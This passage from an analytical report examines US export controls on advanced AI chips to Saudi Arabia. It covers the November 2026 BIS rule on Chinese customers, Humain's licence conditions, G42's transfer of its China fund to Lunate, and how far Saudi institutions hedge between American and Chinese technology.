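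"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or fewer of the faster GB300s. A Saudi operator could rent a modest cluster to Chinese customers without reaching the threshold, but a small part of Humain's approved 35,000 chips would exceed it.

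Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's work among several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that work as a single network. The rule can also apply to chips an operator already has if it later transfers them to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking public comments until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster suggested that companies comment on the threshold and how BIS adds sites together.

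Gulf operators will now have to find out who ultimately owns their customers and track how much computing power Chinese customers use. Suppliers such as Nvidia will probably ask for assurances before they ship, because whether they need a licence can depend on what they know about a data centre's customers. Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese companies from the rest. Congress may add restrictions. Hancock reported that upheaval at Nvidia had given lawmakers new arguments for putting chip-control measures into the annual defence bill, and that Gulf governments worried about slower approvals.

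### Which conditions are on record

Protecting the chips is the best-documented condition for Saudi Arabia, because the Commerce Department itself announced the security and reporting requirements. Their contents remain unknown, but they could range from guards and inventory checks to American supervision of who logs in, an option negotiators were discussing in May 2025.

A published regulation that applies worldwide now sets limits on Chinese customers. It requires a licence above the threshold but does not ban them outright. Humain's private terms may be stricter and may have been in force longer.

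The evidence on Chinese equipment is Amin's account of Humain's guarantee. It is good evidence that Humain made the promise, since he could expect American officials to contradict him if it had not. But the Commerce Department did not mention Huawei when it approved the sale. The May 2025 guidance on Chinese AI chips is public, but it does not cover ordinary Huawei products such as network switches or office phones.

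No published rule requires a Saudi company to keep its Chinese and American supply chains apart. Midha said Alat had received requests to do so, and he remains the only named person to have described them. The rules on who may receive controlled technology would lead to some separation in practice, but a company could satisfy those rules and still have partners from both countries.

The evidence that Washington demanded the sale of Chinese holdings is weaker still. It consists of Bloomberg's anonymously sourced reports of a demand to choose and Albergotti's interpretation a few months later, neither of which mentioned a particular Saudi shareholding. Such a demand was plausible, since G42 did promise Washington that it would sell its Chinese holdings. But selling shares is a poor safeguard against diversion, because a company with no Chinese investments can still rent its chips to a Chinese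 customer. American officials might want a sale for other reasons, such as keeping Chinese partners from learning about the technology or testing a buyer's loyalty.

The Commerce Department named Humain and G42 in its announcement as the companies that had to meet its requirements, and no published condition for the chip sales mentions Alat. But licence terms are mostly confidential, and in 2024 a department spokesperson told Semafor that the agency could not discuss specific licences. Humain's terms could include commitments about other PIF companies. American officials could also have raised Dahua or Lenovo with the Saudi government without putting anything in a licence.

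## How other Gulf institutions handled the same choice

The closest precedent for Midha's promise is the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, which announced three months before his interview that it had already given up its Chinese investments. But a large part of them went to another company overseen by the same sheikh.

### G42 and its China fund

G42 invested in China mainly through the 42XFund, a Shanghai-based technology fund it launched in 2022 with $10 billion, according to Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi's Lunate Takes Over G42's China-Focused Fund*. The fund's best-known purchase was a stake of more than $100 million in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The price valued ByteDance at $220 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UAE's AI firm buys into ByteDance at US$220bil value* (2023), which cited Bloomberg.

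American officials seem to have worried more about G42's suppliers and partners than about its shareholdings. In November 2023 the New York Times reported on its links with Chinese companies, including Huawei, and a senior member of Congress urged the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions. G42 denied the report. It said that since 2022 its strategy had been "not to engage with Chinese companies", according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024). But G42 launched a fund in Shanghai in 2022 and then bought shares in ByteDance, which is hard to reconcile with that strategy.

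During 2023 G42 also held private talks with the Bureau of Industry and Security. People familiar with the talks said G42 agreed to reduce its presence in China or face possible punishment, according to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). One possible punishment was being placed on the Entity List. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a report critical of President Trump's dealings with the Emirates, notes that the US government had evaluated G42 for the list. Nobody has reported a comparable threat against Alat.

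G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times within weeks of the New York Times report that "we cannot work with both sides". On 12 February 2024 he told Bloomberg, "All of our China investments that were previously made are already divested", and said that G42 no longer needed a physical presence in China. In April, after consulting the US and UAE governments, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42.

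Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, later called the deal a positive development because G42 would work with Microsoft instead of Huawei, according to *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024). His reason was about whose equipment G42 used. If that was Washington's main concern, selling the ByteDance shares was more a sign of good faith than a safeguard.

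### Who ended up with the Chinese assets

According to Inc. Arabia, the Financial Times also reported in February 2024 that G42 had disposed of its entire Chinese portfolio, including its ByteDance shares. Bloomberg's account of the February interview named no buyer. In July, Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024) cited unnamed people as saying that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over management of the 42XFund. The fund still had stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com.

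In February, Xiao may have meant that G42 had sold its own interest in the fund, or he may have announced a transfer before it was complete. G42 may also have sold some Chinese holdings to outsiders and transferred the rest. The public reports do not show which shares changed owners, or at what price.

Lunate was tied to G42's parent, Royal Group, the private investment firm of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser and the president's brother. Bloomberg described Lunate as a unit of International Holding Company, in which Royal Group has a majority stake. The Circuit's *Lunate's $105 billion in assets make it an overnight MENA powerhouse* traced Lunate's ownership instead through Chimera, which also belongs to Royal Group.

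The transfer may still have had some value for Washington. It removed the Chinese portfolio from the company that would run American chips, so G42's managers had fewer reasons to deal with Chinese technology firms. But Abu Dhabi's ruling family kept its financial interest in those firms. Bloomberg's sources said it was unclear exactly what G42 had promised to do with the assets, and that Pentagon officials doubted the company would break with China entirely.

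Midha's promise did not rule out a transfer within the PIF. The fund could have moved Alat's share of the Dahua venture to another of its companies, and Alat could truthfully have said that it had divested.

Later US decisions favored G42. A US security review cleared its investment in the American chip designer Cerebras in March 2025. A preliminary agreement that May would have let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, and in November the company received the same chip approval as Humain. Senate Banking Democrats argue in a report that these decisions may have had more to do with money than with G42 leaving China. Four days before Trump's inauguration, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. The report is partisan and does not prove that the purchase led to the approvals,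 but the purchase makes it difficult to treat them simply as a reward for leaving China.

By July 2026 G42 was considering selling its own shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Such a sale would tie G42 to the United States more firmly than the February announcement did, because American shareholders would have a direct financial interest in the company staying on good terms with Washington.

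### A university and an oil company's venture fund

Jinchao Xu, a professor at the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), developed AceGPT, an Arabic-focused language model, with two institutions in Shenzhen, China. Some people at the university feared that it could lose access to American chips because of such projects, according to OODA Loop's *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips*.

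In the autumn of 2024, KAUST's new president, Sir Edward Byrne, signalled that the university would put American technology first and cut its ties with China if they jeopardised its access to American chips, GZERO Media reported. Like Midha, he was describing a future choice, but his condition was easier to recognise. A university would know if it was about to lose its chips, whereas Midha did not say who would decide that a partnership had become a problem.

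KAUST still has an Innovation Hub in Shenzhen, which the Saudi communications minister visited in July 2026. The minister met entrepreneurs from the ninth intake of a programme for founders and discussed how Saudi start-ups could reach the city's manufacturers and investors. The hub's work does not mean that Byrne broke his word, because helping start-ups find a factory is very different from sharing a supercomputer with Chinese researchers. No American official is known to have objected to the hub.

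Prosperity7 Ventures, the venture capital arm of the state oil company Saudi Aramco, made no promise to divest from China. On 31 May 2024, 23 days after Midha's interview appeared, Bloomberg Law's *Saudi Fund Joins $400 Million Financing for China AI Firm Zhipu* (2024) described Prosperity7 as the first known foreign backer of a major Chinese generative AI company, the Beijing chatbot and language model developer Zhipu. Gulf News' *Aramco-owned Saudi fund joins $400 million financing for China AI firm Zhipu* put Zhipu's value in that round at about $3 billion. Prosperity7 was a minority investor, and the size of its share is not known.

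A person close to Prosperity7 told the Financial Times that the aim was to prevent "Silicon Valley dominating this industry", according to Asia Financial. Midha had told Bloomberg that the United States was his number one partner. Both statements could have been honest, because Alat and Aramco had different needs and no evidence suggests that they had agreed on a common position. But Prosperity7 invested in May 2024, which is a reason to doubt that Midha's remark described Saudi policy that month.

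In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu and several of its affiliates on the Entity List for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research, according to the Federal Register (2025). The listing did not require Zhipu's shareholders to sell, and there is no known report that Prosperity7 sold its stake. By April 2025 the fund had led a financing round of 528 million yuan, about $73 million, for Spirit AI, a Chinese developer of AI for robots. One of its co-investors belonged to a Chinese state-owned group, according to DealStreetAsia's *Aramco's Prosperity7 leads $73m financing in China's Spirit AI*.

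### Four promises side by side

| Institution | Who spoke | Promise | Trigger | What it did | What it received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Peng Xiao, February 2024 | Chinese investments already sold; no further presence in China | Talks with the Commerce Department and a threat of punishment | Moved its China fund to a firm under the same sheikh; turned to American suppliers | $1.5 billion from Microsoft; approval for up to 35,000 advanced chips in 2025 |
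| Alat | Amit Midha, May 2024 | To divest from Chinese partnerships | If they became a problem for the United States | No reported divestment; invested $2 billion in Lenovo | No known American benefit linked to the promise |
| KAUST | Edward Byrne, autumn 2024 | To cut ties with China | If they endangered its access to American chips | No reported general break; still had a hub in Shenzhen in 2026 | No known American benefit linked to the promise |
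| Humain | Tareq Amin, October 2025 | Never to buy Huawei equipment | A pending decision on chip exports | Agreed not to let anyone train Chinese frontier models on its computers | Approval for up to 35,000 advanced chips in November 2025 |

G42 made concessions in negotiations where it stood to gain Microsoft's money and avoid sanctions, and Humain made them while waiting for a licence decision. Alat and KAUST spoke about what they would do if a conflict arose, and neither is known to have faced one since. This makes Alat's inaction less surprising. The comparison gives little reason to think either that Midha was insincere or that Alat would have fully divested from China if pressed.

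Four institutions are too few to establish a rule, and they are not independent of each other. Three are Saudi, and the PIF owns two of those. All four made public statements when they wanted American technology or partners. A company that quietly refused or complied with an American request would not appear in the table. Prosperity7 would complicate the pattern further, since it invested in Chinese AI without offering reassurance and is not known to have suffered consequences.

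### Chinese technology in the kingdom in 2026

Saudi institutions kept seeking Chinese technology after Humain won its chip approval. The deals vary in how closely they relate to AI computing, the part of the trade that most concerns American export officials.

The clearest case is cloud computing. At the LEAP conference in Riyadh around the start of September, ByteDance's business cloud company, BytePlus, announced a partnership with the Saudi telecoms operator Mobily to build BytePlus's first physical cloud infrastructure in the Middle East, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Tencent Cloud, which had already invested $150 million in the kingdom, obtained a licence to serve government and financial clients.

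Cloud infrastructure can run AI, but neither deal is known to involve advanced American chips. Ordinary servers for storing bank records would raise few export questions. BytePlus would struggle to get a licence for Nvidia's best processors in Riyadh, and Mobily might need to consider the November 2026 rule on Chinese customers.

Humain commissioned an Arabic-language model from the Chinese AI company MiniMax. Semafor's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026) also reported that Humain, as part of its deal for American export licences, had agreed not to let the most advanced Chinese models be trained on its computers. It would still offer its customers Chinese open-source models running in its Saudi data centres.

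These terms make sense as a precaution against remote access. Training a leading model on Humain's chips would give a Chinese company a great deal of computing power, whereas running a finished Chinese model for a Saudi bank gives that power to the bank. It is not known where MiniMax will train the Arabic model, and it is unclear whether such a model would count as frontier.

Saudi communications minister Abdullah Alswaha talked with Huawei about expanding cooperation in AI and cloud services during his July visit to Shenzhen, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Communications Minister Meets with Chinese Tech Giants, Visits KAUST Innovation Hub* (2026). He also met the Chinese company Intellifusion to evaluate joint work on inference chips, which run trained AI models. The ministry announced no purchase from either company. Alswaha also discussed robots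 with UBTECH and met 20 Saudi students who had completed an AI course run by Huawei.

In June the digital arm of the state-owned National Housing Company had signed agreements, also in Shenzhen, with Huawei, Lenovo and ByteDance. Arab News' *Saudi NHC Innovation signs AI, smart-city partnerships with Huawei, Lenovo and ByteDance* (2026) described them as partnerships in AI and smart cities. They could cover anything from building-management software to a server room, but no computing capacity is known to be part of them. The Chinese company WeRide plans to put up to 10,000 robotaxis in Riyadh, with AI running inside the cars, but this does not by itself give China access to AI data centres.

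Humain's promise on Huawei evidently did not stop the minister or the state housing business from dealing with the company. American companies kept the larger position in the Saudi market. Amazon's cloud business was building $5.3 billion of data centres there, and Elon Musk's xAI chose the kingdom for its first data centre outside the United States.

### Will Saudi Arabia choose?

Political analysts say a country is hedging when it keeps useful ties with two rival powers to avoid depending wholly on either. Schwartz (2025), in *Thicker Than Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledges that Saudi Arabia has a history of hedging but predicts that it "will abandon China when America asks". She wrote the column for the *Harvard Business Law Review* as a second-year law student.

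Her summary presents Midha's remark as an announcement by Saudi Arabia that it would divest from Chinese AI. Later in the column she is more careful, finding "no indication that he speaks for the PIF" and asking whether the promise would hold if China became the leading market for AI and chips. So her prediction has to rest on her other arguments.

In August 2023 President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in sensitive Chinese technology. The order applied to Americans, but Schwartz thought the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) might extend the same reasoning to Saudi investors. CFIUS reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks, and the PIF has large ones, including $8 billion in the carmaker Lucid. No case has come to light in which CFIUS made a Saudi investor give up a Chinese holding. The United States applied pressure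 through chip licences instead. CFIUS was fairly accommodating to G42 when it cleared the company's investment in Cerebras.

She also cites G42's sale of its ByteDance stake as evidence that American pressure works. It did work up to a point, since G42 changed its suppliers and stopped managing a Chinese fund. But the fund moved to Lunate, so the same ruling family kept the assets, which makes the case a much weaker precedent for abandoning China.

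Schwartz argues from history that Saudi rulers put their country's security and economy first. During the Second World War, King Ibn Saud helped the Allies while writing to Hitler and buying arms from the Axis. He declined to support a coup against the British in Baghdad because his people needed British food imports. He was hedging, and chose a side only where the two relationships conflicted. This history supports her prediction if American and Chinese technology are incompatible, but in 2026 Saudi institutions were using both.

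Her claim that the United States leads in AI has held up better, and American companies still dominate the Saudi market. She infers that, while this lasts, the kingdom "will likely turn down investment opportunities in Chinese AI". Prosperity7's investment in Spirit AI counts against that view. Humain's work with MiniMax is a purchase, not an investment, but it also suggests that Saudi companies do not consider Chinese AI off limits.

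Finally, Schwartz expects Saudi Arabia to give up Chinese AI before it risks American protection against Iran or help with a civilian nuclear programme. That is plausible, but nothing since has properly tested it. The published conditions for Humain's chips concern neither subject, and Washington has not publicly demanded that Saudi Arabia abandon Chinese AI entirely. The closest support for her view is that Humain gave up Huawei equipment and accepted limits on Chinese training when its access to American chips depended on it, though it kept other Chinese ties.

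In *How Saudi Arabia Bent China to Its Technoscientific Ambitions* (2023), Al-Sudairi, Hai and Alahmad argue that the Saudi state works with China to build up its own technical and industrial strength, and that Saudi priorities steer the relationship. The kingdom was seeking foreign technology long before the current rivalry over chips. In the 1980s its main science agency sought technology from the United States, Canada and Taiwan, and by the 1990s Saudi planners worried that the country could buy technology it could not adapt or produce.

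That account fits Alat well, since it wanted factories in the kingdom whether its partners came from China, Japan or America. It also explains why the Lenovo plant could matter more to Saudi officials than Lenovo's nationality. But the Carnegie Endowment published the paper on 1 August 2023, the month Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement. Saudi priorities can explain why Humain wanted AI data centres, but not why it had to promise to keep Huawei out of them.

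Saudi Arabia may be able to avoid a general choice between the United States and China by dividing the work between them. American companies can supply the most sensitive computing, while Chinese ones make laptops, run robotaxis and provide some cloud services. Humain's terms suggest that work within AI can also be divided, since they bar Chinese developers from training on its machines but let its customers use Chinese open models. This lets the kingdom hedge without asking American officials to trust every Chinese partner equally. Washington can still redraw the boundary, as it did in November 2026 with its rule on Chinese customers.
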